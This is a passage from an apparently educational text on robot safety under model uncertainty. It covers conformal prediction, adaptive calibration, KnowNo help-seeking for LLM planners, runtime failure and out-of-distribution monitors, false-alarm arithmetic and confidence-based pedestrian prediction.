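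## Error guarantees that need no assumed distribution

Robust planning protects a robot only within the range of models its designer chose. *Conformal prediction* instead uses a record of past errors to put a region around each prediction. These regions contain the true outcome at a rate the designer picks, such as 90%, whether the predictor is good or bad. This is a *model-free guarantee*, a bound on error that doesn't rest on a stated probability distribution, so the designer doesn't need to know how large the noise is or whether it follows a bell curve.

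### Sorting past errors

Suppose the delivery robot forecasts a pedestrian's path over the next five seconds, and its designer has recordings of 99 pedestrians that played no part in building the forecaster. The recipe from Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, then runs as follows:

1. Choose a score that grows with the error. Here it is the largest distance, at any moment in the five seconds, between the pedestrian's forecast and actual positions.
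2. Calculate the score for each of the 99 recordings and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position (number of scores + 1) × (1 − error limit), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 scores and an error limit of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.8 m.
4. For a new pedestrian, output every path that would score no more than the cut-off. These paths fill a tube with a radius of 0.8 m around the forecast.

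To prove the guarantee, we can wait until the new pedestrian has walked past, add their score to the other 99, and sort all 100. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions (ignoring ties). It is within the cut-off exactly when it lands in one of the first 90, so the tube has a 90% probability of containing the whole path.

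These guarantees assume only that the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the forecasts. If the software assumed that everybody stands still, the 90th smallest error might be 6 m. The guarantee would still hold, but the tube would block the corridor. Angelopoulos and Bates similarly note that scores that are pure noise give valid but useless sets.

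Strict error limits need a lot of data. With 99 scores and an error limit of 1%, the cut-off is the largest score. With 98 scores, the cut-off would have to be the 99th smallest, which doesn't exist. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds an infinite score to the list in this case, which makes the region unlimited. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million, a designer would need 999,999 recordings.

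The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 pedestrians the designer might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points and is usually between 84% and 95%. A designer who wants more certainty can record more pedestrians or aim for a stricter limit than necessary.

A planner can use the tube by adding its radius to the distance it normally keeps. If the robot must stay 0.5 m away from people, it stays 1.3 m away from the forecast path. Because the score is the worst error over all five seconds, the 10% applies to the whole path, however closely errors at neighbouring moments are related.

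Conformal prediction can account for the hidden sensor offset that made the Kalman filter overconfident. If the 99 recordings came from 99 robots, each with its own offset, the scores include the effect of those offsets, and a hundredth robot is exchangeable with the rest. If they all came from one robot, the guarantee doesn't extend to another robot.

### Asking a person when several actions remain

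The same method works for choosing between actions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a large language model, a network trained to predict text. Such a model can be confident in a bad plan, and the instructions are often ambiguous. For example, if a robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave and there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which one is meant.

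The KnowNo method has a language model propose four next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. In scenarios that people have labelled, the score is 1 minus the probability of the correct letter, and these scores set the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks for help. It acts on its own only when exactly one option remains.

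A person who sees the correct option in the set picks it, so the plan can fail only when the set omits that option. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores the whole task by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. Option E is "something else", which the robot can act on because a person who picks it also supplies the missing action.

Ren and colleagues calibrated the method on 400 examples, which took about four hours to label for multi-step tasks. They wanted the guaranteed success rate to hold with 99% confidence for that set of examples, so they had to set the cut-off for a higher rate. By our calculation, guaranteeing 85% success requires aiming for about 89%.

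In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closest overall to its target of 85%. The researchers then tried it on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a threshold, and with a robot that never asks.

| Task | Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
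|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | matched to KnowNo | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting food | Never asks | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | matched to KnowNo | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never asks | none | 62% | 51% | never |

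Asking for help made a large difference to success, and KnowNo matched Simple Set's planning success with fewer questions. The researchers had to tune Simple Set for this comparison because, with its threshold at the nominal 75%, it asked for help at 87% of the sorting steps.

The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, short of 85%, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the gripper's execution of it. Ren and colleagues name this as their main limitation, along with the assumption that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. They also assume that people answer correctly. If the kitchen helper picked the wrong option in 5% of answers, success would fall by about 3 points. A robot that asks at least once in 92% of trials also saves people little attention and spends time waiting for answers.

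A weaker language model leads to more questions. In a comparison without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of content. KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. Many of the extra questions were presumably not caused by ambiguous instructions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions later work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of uncertainty. The distinction is useful because a person can easily say which bowl they meant but may not want to do the robot's planning for it.

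*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce small sets so that the robot asks fewer questions, and reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than its baselines. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes images as well as text and chooses between candidate actions whose outcomes the robot has predicted. Its score penalises leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all the plausible choices instead of guessing what the user meant. Both papers keep KnowNo's central assumption that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

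### Who bears the errors

Suppose that 90% of the recorded pedestrians were adults and 10% were children. A tube that misses 5% of the adults and 55% of the children has an overall error rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so the guarantee holds even though the robot is wrong about most of the children. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses that coverage is averaged jointly over possible calibration sets and new cases, and does not apply to the specific case at hand.

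No method can fully repair this. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) cites proofs that finite data cannot, in general, give exact coverage for every individual kind of case, but shows that it can for every group on a list. The designer could therefore set a larger cut-off for children than for adults, provided the robot can tell them apart. But somebody has to think of the groups, and each group needs its own recordings, at least nine for an error limit of 10%. The recordings may not include anyone kneeling to pick up keys, for example.

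The average miss rate also changes with the mix of people. If the robot moves from the office to a school where 90% of pedestrians are children, the same tube misses 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 5%, or 50%, of the time. Exchangeability no longer holds, but the planner still assumes a 10% error rate. A workshop at the robotics conference RSS (2025) listed how to handle such shifts as an open question. An alarm for unfamiliar input might detect the move, but the robot can also respond to the misses themselves.

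### Adjusting the error setting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the error limit used for the cut-off change while the system runs. After each prediction, the rule is

new error setting = old error setting + step × (target − miss), where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside

With a target of 10% and their step of 0.005, each success raises the setting by 0.0005, which tends to shrink the next region. Each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which tends to enlarge the next region. These changes cancel out when there are nine successes for every miss.

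Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run error rate then approaches the target for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent has chosen to cause trouble. The proof rests on the fact that the setting can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the rule makes the region unlimited, so the next prediction cannot miss and the setting rises. Above 1, the region is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the setting falls. After T predictions, adding up all the changes gives

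setting = starting value + step × (target × T − number of misses)

Because the left side stays between −0.005 and 1.005, the number of misses must stay close to 10% of T. If the setting starts at 0.1, the number of misses can be at most 21 above that figure and at most 181 below it. In 10,000 predictions, the robot would miss between 819 and 1,021 times, whatever the pedestrians did.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily swings in share prices. They examined 12 stocks and feature four for which a fixed error setting clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose price swings during the 2008 financial crisis often fell outside the fixed method's regions. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90% for all 12 stocks. However, they measured coverage over windows of about two years, so ten misses in a row would lower the average by only two percentage points.

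Roboticists have since taken up the rule. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies it to a *world model*, a learned network that predicts how a scene will develop. The network's prediction errors determine how much uncertainty the safety analysis has to allow for.

The step that makes the proof work also lets the guarantee hold even when the robot's forecasts are useless. Suppose the forecaster is so poor that every new error exceeds all the earlier ones. Every limited region then misses the pedestrian, and the setting falls until the region becomes unlimited. In the long run, the robot gets nine unlimited regions for every miss, which gives the guaranteed 10% error rate. It could achieve the same rate without looking at the pedestrian, by predicting "anywhere" nine times out of ten and "nowhere" the tenth time. A planner that has to avoid the whole region finds no acceptable path when the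 region is unlimited, so the robot can only stop or switch to some other behaviour.

A designer needs to check the size of the prediction regions as well as the error rate. Frequent unlimited regions are a sign that the forecaster has failed, even though coverage looks perfect.

### The next second

A guarantee on the long-run error rate also does not limit when the errors happen. Suppose the robot makes ten short forecasts a second while two people stand talking in the corridor. The forecasts are almost perfect, and 80 seconds of successes raise the error setting from 0.1 to 0.5. The cut-off is now around the median of the past errors, so the region is much smaller. If a child then runs out of a doorway, the robot could miss up to 112 times in a row, for about 11 seconds, before the region becomes unlimited. The number of misses over the whole 91 seconds would still be within the guarantee.

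The regions are smallest after a quiet period, which leaves the robot poorly prepared for surprises. Long forecasts also add delay, because the robot must wait five seconds to learn whether a five-second forecast was right.

A larger step makes the robot react faster. With a step of 0.05, the robot in the corridor would reach an unlimited region after 12 misses, or 1.2 seconds. But starting from the normal setting of 0.1, it would need only three misses, so it would keep stopping unnecessarily. Gibbs and Candès describe the same trade-off, in which a larger step adapts faster but makes the regions swing between too small and too large.

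Some of the swinging in region size happens even when nothing has changed, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) explains. An ideal region with a 10% chance of missing each time would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 predictions, but chance alone would commonly make the total 30 higher or lower. The adaptive rule allows at most 21 more than 1,000. To hold the total closer than chance would, it has to enlarge the regions after bad luck and shrink them after good luck, even though past luck doesn't help predict the next pedestrian.

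Gui and colleagues prove that an algorithm can keep the long-run guarantee for all data and, on well-behaved data, still be about as accurate at each moment as ordinary conformal prediction, provided the permitted gap between the long-run error rate and the target shrinks no faster than 1/√T. A tighter limit on the gap makes the algorithm less accurate at individual moments. Their algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running total is about to break the limit.

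This removes unnecessary swings but doesn't help with the child in the doorway. As Gui and colleagues note, a guarantee for each moment requires some assumption about the data. Guaranteeing that a robot has a 90% chance of being right about the next second requires some reason to think that the next second will resemble the past.

### When the robot's own plan changes the data

Even if the robot stays in the same corridor with the same people, its own behaviour can break exchangeability. Suppose the designer recorded pedestrians around a fast robot. Conformal prediction gives a wide tube, so the robot slows down. Pedestrians who used to wait now step out in front of it, so the recordings no longer describe how they behave.

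*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with a simulated car and a pedestrian who backs away when the car comes close. The forecaster ignored this reaction by design. Each planning episode had 1,000 runs, and the target coverage was 90%. Two versions that kept their first calibration ended up with coverage near zero and a tube radius of about 0.54, when the tube needed a radius of about 0.78.

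Recalibrating after every episode didn't maintain coverage at first. The car began with a very wide margin and passed far from the pedestrian, who hardly reacted, so the measured errors were small. The next tube was therefore narrow, the car passed close by, and the pedestrian moved out of the tube. Coverage fell to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the radius stopped changing. In this simulation, such misses are less dangerous than they sound because the pedestrian always moves away from the car, but they would be more dangerous if a person stepped toward it.

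The researchers' repair is to add an allowance for the reaction before changing the plan:

new radius = measured cut-off + (greatest effect of a change of plan on other people's paths) × (size of the change)

The new plan depends on the new radius, so the paper also gives a shortcut that uses a single number, κ, to bound how strongly a change in radius affects other people's paths. When the measured cut-off is smaller than the old radius, the new radius is (cut-off + κ × old radius) ÷ (1 + κ). In a second simulation, with drones, the starting radius was 8 m, the first cut-off was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the new radius was 3.82 m. Over five updates, the radius shrank to about 1 m. Both simulations kept the intended coverage throughout.

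However, the repair again requires an assumption about behaviour. The designer must know a limit on how strongly people react to the robot, and must start with a radius that is already safe. These requirements are less demanding than knowing a full probability distribution, but meeting them takes the same kind of judgement as choosing an uncertainty set. A child who runs toward the robot out of curiosity may exceed any limit based on adults. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover the drone experiment, where the radius settled anyway. The experiment also doesn't show that the repair prevents crashes, because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way and every method tested avoided collisions.

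Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead repeat the cycle of calibrating, driving and recording until the results stop changing. They prove that the results settle if each round changes behaviour less than the one before, and report success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents. They aim for a guarantee that applies only once the results have settled, so the robot still needs other protection during the earlier rounds.

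Collecting those rounds with real people would be slow and possibly dangerous, so *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates them. It notes that recordings of people without a robot don't show how they would react to one. It therefore simulates a crowd's reaction to the robot's latest plan, calibrates on the result and plans again. The robot can do this before it moves, but the errors it sorts come from simulated people. The 90% guarantee holds in the corridor only if real pedestrians are exchangeable with the simulated ones.

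## Detecting that the model no longer fits

Robust plans protect a robot only while the world stays within the set of models they were designed for, and conformal regions only while new data resemble the data used to calibrate them. The robot may get no warning when these conditions fail, so it needs a separate detector that compares what it senses or does with what its model predicts. Such detectors monitor a filter's prediction errors, the inputs to a learned component, or progress on the task.

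### Testing the filter's prediction errors

Before each reading, a Kalman filter predicts both the reading and the likely size of its own error. Suppose the delivery robot measures its position along and across the corridor, and the filter expects the gaps between reading and prediction to have a standard deviation of 10 cm along the corridor and 5 cm across it. For each reading, the detector calculates

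test value = (gap along)² ÷ (predicted variance along) + (gap across)² ÷ (predicted variance across)

A reading that is 22 cm off along the corridor and 8 cm off across it gives a test value of 4.84 + 2.56 = 7.40. (If errors in the two directions are correlated, the calculation also needs their covariance.) When the model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, the test value has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and its probability of exceeding x is e^(−x/2). That probability is 5% at x = 5.99, so a detector with a limit of 5.99 raises an alarm at 7.40.

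A single alarm is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Even with a correct model, 5% of readings exceed the limit, which at ten readings a second means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers therefore add up the test values over a window. With a correct model, the total over 50 readings averages 100 and exceeds 124.3 only 5% of the time. If the real errors are 30% larger than the model assumes, a single reading exceeds its limit 17% of the time, which is hard to tell from 5%, but the total exceeds 124.3 about 98% of the time.

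Padding the noise settings, which earlier made the filter more tolerant of errors, also makes this test less sensitive. If the designer doubles every assumed standard deviation, each test value falls to a quarter, and the total over 50 readings averages 25 instead of the normal 100. The real errors could then double before the total reached 100. An unusually low total shows that the robot is more cautious than its errors warrant.

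Squaring the gaps discards their signs, which are useful evidence when a fault always shifts the gaps in the same direction. For example, the hallway robot's worn wheel makes it fall 10 cm short on every move. Its gaps average −12 cm, and their predicted standard deviation is also 12 cm. Over 20 moves, the sum of squares exceeds its 95% limit only about three-quarters of the time. The average of the gaps is a much more sensitive test here, because chance alone would usually keep it within about 5 cm of zero.

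Large gaps between predictions and observations show that something is wrong but don't identify the fault. Peddi and Bezzo (2023), in *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots*, trained a monitor to do this. They ran a wheeled robot with various sensor and motor faults and recorded the gaps between its predicted and actual position and heading, along with the controller in use. They used these records to build a decision tree, a series of threshold tests that leads to a diagnosis a person can read. Different faults can produce almost the same path, so the monitor also checks nearby training examples and reports any other faults found there. This is better than giving a single confident answer, but the monitor can only report faults it was trained on.

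### A bias that leaves no trace

The worn wheel is detectable because the range sensor contradicts the prediction. A constant offset in the only position sensor, like the one that made the robot in the earlier example five times too confident, contradicts nothing. Once the filter has settled, its prediction contains the same offset as the readings from which it came:

reading = true position + offset + noise

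prediction = true position + offset + remaining error

gap = noise − remaining error

The gaps have the same distribution whether the offset is zero or half a metre, so no test of the gaps can detect it, no matter how long the window is.

A sudden sensor offset raises the test value only briefly. Suppose somebody knocks the hallway robot's range sensor, and from then on every reading is 30 cm too high. The first gap between reading and prediction contains the whole 30 cm and gives a test value of 6.2, above the limit of 3.84 for one dimension. But the filter moves its estimate 83% of the way towards each new reading, so the next gap contains only 5 cm of the shift and the one after that less than 1 cm. The test values soon look normal, but the position estimate is 30 cm off. When such an alarm stops by itself, the filter may have absorbed the fault into its estimate.

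A slow drift may never raise an alarm. If the sensor drifts by 1 mm per reading, the gaps average 1.2 mm, against a normal scatter of 12 cm. The detector would need about 40,000 readings to distinguish that average from chance, but the robot would be off by 30 cm after 300.

The robot can detect all of these faults by comparing a sensor's readings with those of a second sensor, or with the position of a door on its map. If two sensors consistently disagree by half a metre, at least one is wrong, but the robot needs a third source to tell which. The sources must also fail independently, because two sensors on the same bent bracket can share the same error and still agree.

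### Scores for unfamiliar input

A neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image doesn't predict its next input, so there is no prediction to compare with what the camera records. The network's confidence is a poor substitute, because such networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on images unlike their training data. Engineers call these images *out-of-distribution*. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) describes several ways to score how unusual an input is. A detector can measure the distance between a new image and the training images, or estimate how probable the new image is under a distribution fitted to them. Both methods usually work better on the features that a network extracts from an image than on the raw pixels.

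Another score comes from training several networks on the same task and comparing their outputs. For example, five networks might each estimate the probability that a shape in the corridor is a person. For an adult in good light, their estimates might be 0.91, 0.93, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.92, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. For somebody in a carnival costume, they might be 0.95, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The estimates can differ more on strange images because the training data constrain them only on familiar ones. But a large difference isn't guaranteed, and five networks trained only on daylight images may all make the same mistake at night.

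*Random network distillation* does a similar job with two networks. Engineers give the first random weights and leave it untrained, then train the second to copy the first's output on familiar data. The second network copies well on inputs like its training data and poorly on others, so the difference between the two outputs serves as the score.

All these scores depend on the input looking different from the training data. If a delivery drone's motors wear out, its camera images may look as they did in training, but the drone no longer moves as its learned model predicts. Sinha and colleagues note that the usual methods generally apply only when the inputs change and the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. The test of prediction errors is better suited to this case because it compares the drone's predicted movement with its actual movement.

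### Unfamiliar or dangerous

Sinha and colleagues' drone also shows that a robot needs more than a good unfamiliarity score to decide when to raise an alarm. The drone's vision system may fail to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed or a nearby tree. Both objects may be equally unlike the training images, but only the tree is likely to cause a crash. Sinha and colleagues argue that a monitor should evaluate how an error in one component would affect the whole robot, given what the robot is about to do.

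A learned component can still work in unfamiliar scenes. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to wipe up a spill with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one, and it could still succeed. It could also occasionally fold a towel that started out crumpled beside a blue spatula, though it usually failed. Neither the crumpled start nor the spatula had appeared in training. An alarm for novelty would flag every successful run in these scenes as a problem.

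A low unfamiliarity score doesn't show that the robot's next action is safe, because familiar input can also lead to dangerous mistakes. A network may do badly on a rare kind of image because its training data contained only a few examples, and a robot can misjudge an ordinary pedestrian.

### Predicting that the task will fail

Some recent monitors try to predict whether the robot will finish its task, rather than whether its situation is novel. They are used on robots that learn from demonstrations and move in short sequences, or chunks. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents one called FIPER, which combines two scores.

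FIPER's first measure is random network distillation, applied to the features that the robot's own network extracts from its observations. The second measures how undecided the robot is about its next movements. FIPER samples a batch of possible action chunks from the robot's network, sorts the movements into bins and calculates their entropy. Variance would be misleading, because demonstrations often contain several good ways to do the same thing. If four of eight sampled movements pass an obstacle on the left and four on the right, the variance is large, but the entropy is only 1 bit. If all eight fall into different bins, the entropy is 3 bits, and the robot has no clear plan.

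FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal prediction, using a few successful runs and no examples of failure. They report that FIPER was more accurate overall than earlier methods in five simulated and real environments, and raised its alarms sooner.

Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms, but it also makes FIPER miss some failures. If a robot enters an unfamiliar scene and commits firmly to a wrong movement, its novelty score is high but its entropy is low, so FIPER raises no alarm. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this case because it only limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, provided new successes resemble the recorded ones. Guaranteeing that FIPER catches a certain share of failures would require recordings of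 failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

Xu and colleagues' monitor, FAIL-Detect, compares a single score with a threshold that changes during the task, because a score that is normal while the gripper approaches a towel may be abnormal while it folds one. Of the scores they tested, those that a network had learned from successful runs mostly worked better. The best one estimates how improbable the current observation is. Römer and colleagues object that a monitor that checks only observations can miss early signs of trouble in the robot's planned movements.

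Other monitors use vision-language models. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a general vision-language model a video of the robot, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks it whether the robot is failing. The paper tested this with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a model can recognise when a robot is moving smoothly but making no progress, but Römer and colleagues point out that it reacts only once the error is visible. *RAFAIL* (2026) uses a vision-language model only before the robot starts work, to mark which relations matter at each stage of a successful demonstration, such as the one between gripper and cup. A smaller monitor then tracks those relations while the robot works.

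*ActProbe* (2026) uses only the robot's movement commands, so it doesn't need access to the network that produces them. It raises alarms before a failure is recognisable on video. On new tasks, its early warnings scored 9.0% higher than those of competing methods on ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. On a combined measure of accuracy and earliness, its average lead was 12.7%. These figures, which come from the monitor's own developers, show that it ranks runs better than competing methods, but they don't measure how often an operator would face a false alarm.

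To judge a monitor, an operator needs three numbers: the share of failures it catches, the share of successful runs it interrupts, and how early it reacts. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) defines reaction time as the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, counting only runs with an alarm. This definition can make a poor monitor look fast. If one monitor catches all ten failures after an average of 12 seconds and another catches only the three most obvious after 5 seconds, the second appears faster. Even an early alarm helps only if enough time remains to act on it, and a robot that is about to drop a glass may have less than a second.

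### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one moment in 10,000 is a real model violation. A detector catches 99% of these moments and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of normal ones. In a million moments, about 28 hours at ten a second, the counts are

| | Moments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 100 | 99 |
| Model still fits | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. Catching the one missed violation would barely raise that share. The robot would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half its alarms to be right, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 normal moments to about 1 in 10,000, which is as rare as the violations.

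The same arithmetic applies to whole tasks, where a smaller share of a monitor's alarms are correct if the robot rarely fails. If a monitor catches 90% of failed runs and interrupts 5% of successful ones, 89% of its alarms are correct when the robot fails in 30% of its runs, but only 15% are correct when it fails in 1%. Many tests of monitors provoke failures on purpose, and so overstate how often the alarms would be correct in everyday use.

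One remedy is to wait for an alarm to persist. If false alarms at different moments are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a million. A violation that lasts long enough triggers three in a row 97% of the time, so about 99% of triple alarms would indicate a real violation.

But false alarms are rarely independent. If sunlight on a wet floor triggers a false alarm now, it will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Then three false alarms in a row occur in 0.64% of cases, and only about 1.5% of triple alarms are correct, hardly better than before. Sinha and colleagues make the general point that a robot's inputs are correlated over time. A car's vision system may have been trained on shuffled images from many kinds of weather, but any one trip will probably involve only one kind. Requiring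 alarms to persist therefore filters out sporadic errors, such as those caused by a single blurred frame, but does little about false alarms caused by a harmless condition that lasts all afternoon.

Waiting for two extra readings at ten a second also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 30 cm. Sinha and colleagues ask how many missed detections in a row would cause a failure, and how to anticipate that before it is too late. The answer depends on speed and distance, so a fixed waiting period will be too long in some situations and needlessly short in others.

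Another remedy is to raise an alarm only when the suspected violation could affect what the robot is about to do. Suppose that 2% of the 9,999 false alarms concern something within the robot's stopping distance, and so do 40 of the 99 correct ones. An alarm limited to that distance would sound about 240 times in 28 hours, and 17% of its alarms would be right. It would not sound for the other 59 real violations, but the robot does not yet have to react to them.

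A consequence-based alarm can fail because the robot uses the model that is in doubt to work out what could affect it. If the vision system has missed a tree, the robot has no object whose distance it can check. The alarm is more trustworthy when it relies on something simpler than the main model, such as a separate range sensor and a generous upper limit on how fast anything nearby can move.

How reliable an alarm must be depends on what the robot does when it sounds. An alarm that is right 1% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the probability of a violation from 0.01% to 1%. If the robot responds by slowing down for a second, the response is worthwhile whenever the harm it prevents is more than about a hundred times the harm caused by the delay. If the robot responds by stopping and calling a technician, the same alarm would make the robot useless.

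### Checking competence before setting out

Some tasks are beyond a robot from the start, and a check before departure can identify them earlier than an alarm during the trip. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a robot report several measures of confidence to the person who assigns the task. In its example, a self-driving truck delivers doughnuts and must avoid a motorcycle gang that steals them. A dispatcher who doesn't know how the software works has to decide whether to send the truck.

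The first measure asks whether the plan is likely to turn out well enough. The truck simulates its plan many times and scores each run, with points for arriving and penalties for delay and capture. The dispatcher's side sets a minimum acceptable score. The measure is then

outcome confidence = (average excess − average shortfall) ÷ (average excess + average shortfall)

Both averages include every run, counting it as zero in the average that doesn't apply to it. If half the runs end 25 points above the minimum and half end 5 points below it, the result is (12.5 − 2.5) ÷ (12.5 + 2.5), or about 0.67. The result can range from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when none does.

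In one test with 10,000 simulated deliveries, the gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of them, and the confidence was below zero even though the plan was the best possible for that model. Israelsen and colleagues then compared three road layouts. Where capture was unavoidable, the measure correctly indicated that the truck had no chance. It was higher where escape was possible, and much higher still where several routes led to the goal.

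As they acknowledge, very different risks can produce the same confidence value. An even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10 gives 0.33, and so does a 99% chance of gaining 2 with a 1% chance of losing 99. A dispatcher would want to know which risk applied, especially if the large loss was an injury.

The second measure indicates whether the truck's planner is good enough for the task by comparing its scores with those of a trusted planner that is allowed far more computing time. A value of 1 means that the two are about equally good, 0 that the truck's planner is much worse, and 2 that it is much better. Running the trusted planner before every delivery would take too long, so the researchers trained a pair of neural networks on 341 random road layouts to predict its results.

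They first checked the measure by running the planners directly, without those networks. On a map with 13 intersections, the trusted planner looked nine moves ahead. Planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well, and those that looked one to three ahead did much worse. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 ahead matched it. Planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead, which was enough on the small map, did very badly. A person who had watched the truck succeed on the small map could easily have missed that the same planner would do badly on the large one.

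Looking further ahead did not always make a planner more competent. On the large map, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that these intermediate planners detected enough danger to hesitate but not enough to find a way round it, and lost points by loitering.

The dispatcher needs both measures. If the planner runs out of time and produces a bad plan, the outcome confidence drops to −1, just as it would if the roads made success impossible. Only the second measure shows the dispatcher that more computing time might help.

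Both measures still assume that the robot's model is correct. If the motorcycles are twice as fast as the model predicts, the simulation uses the slower speed, and the truck may report high confidence just before the gang catches it. Good results in these tests are therefore not evidence that the check would detect a model violation. Israelsen and colleagues also propose a measure of the model's validity, but they don't evaluate it. It would compare the model's predictions with logs of past deliveries, which don't exist for a new road network.

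A more direct approach would be to list every assumption and check each one. They doubt that this can work for a complex robot, because the number of assumptions is enormous and designers cannot know in advance which will matter. A false assumption may also be harmless, for instance if the gang's motorcycles break down.

The check before departure is more useful if the robot can repeat it along the way. Israelsen and colleagues describe related work in which a robot compares its observations with its model's predictions as it travels, and recalculates its outcome confidence when the observations become too surprising. However, the robot still needs a model to recalculate, and the surprising observations are evidence against its current one.

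## Adjusting how much the robot trusts its model

A robot that doubts its model can keep using it but make its predictions vaguer the less accurate they have been. A graded measure of trust, or *model confidence*, lets the robot give a pedestrian a little more room after a small prediction error and much more after a large one, whereas a threshold alarm only switches between two states. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) identifies such a measure within a common model of human behaviour.

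### From rationality to confidence

The model supposes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. It gives each action a value, Q, and then

probability of an action = exp(β × its value) ÷ (sum of exp(β × value) over all actions)

In Fisac and colleagues' example, a pedestrian is walking to a known spot, and an action's value is minus the length of the step plus the distance that remains after it, so a shorter total gives a higher value. If the pedestrian is 10 m from the spot, the total is 10 m for a 1 m step straight ahead and about 11 m for a 1 m step to the side, so the sidestep's value is about 1 lower. The probabilities of the actions depend only on such differences in value.

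In the model, the number β sets how closely people follow the values. At 0 they pick actions at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best one. Researchers usually call β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues object that someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, even if a robot that can't see the coffee would not have predicted the detour. They therefore treat β as the robot's confidence in its model.

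The robot holds a belief over about ten values of β and updates it with Bayes' rule after every movement it observes.

Suppose the delivery robot uses only three values of β. The pedestrian can step straight ahead, which has a value of 0, or step left or right, each of which has a value of −1. The pedestrian then takes one step left.

| β | Chance of a step left at this β | Belief before | Belief after |
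|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 80% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 21% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 10% | 60% |

After seeing one step to the left, the robot has almost ruled out the high value of β. Averaged over its new belief, the chance that the next step also goes left is 28%, up from 5%. A robot with β fixed at 10 would put that chance at 0.005% no matter how many steps to the left it had seen.

To predict further ahead, the robot applies the same probabilities again from each position the pedestrian might reach. When β is high, the predicted positions form a narrow beam toward the goal, and when β is low, they spread out in all directions. Fisac and colleagues use a planner that rejects any point on a path where the computed chance of hitting the person exceeds 1%, so it generally leaves the person more room when the predictions spread out.

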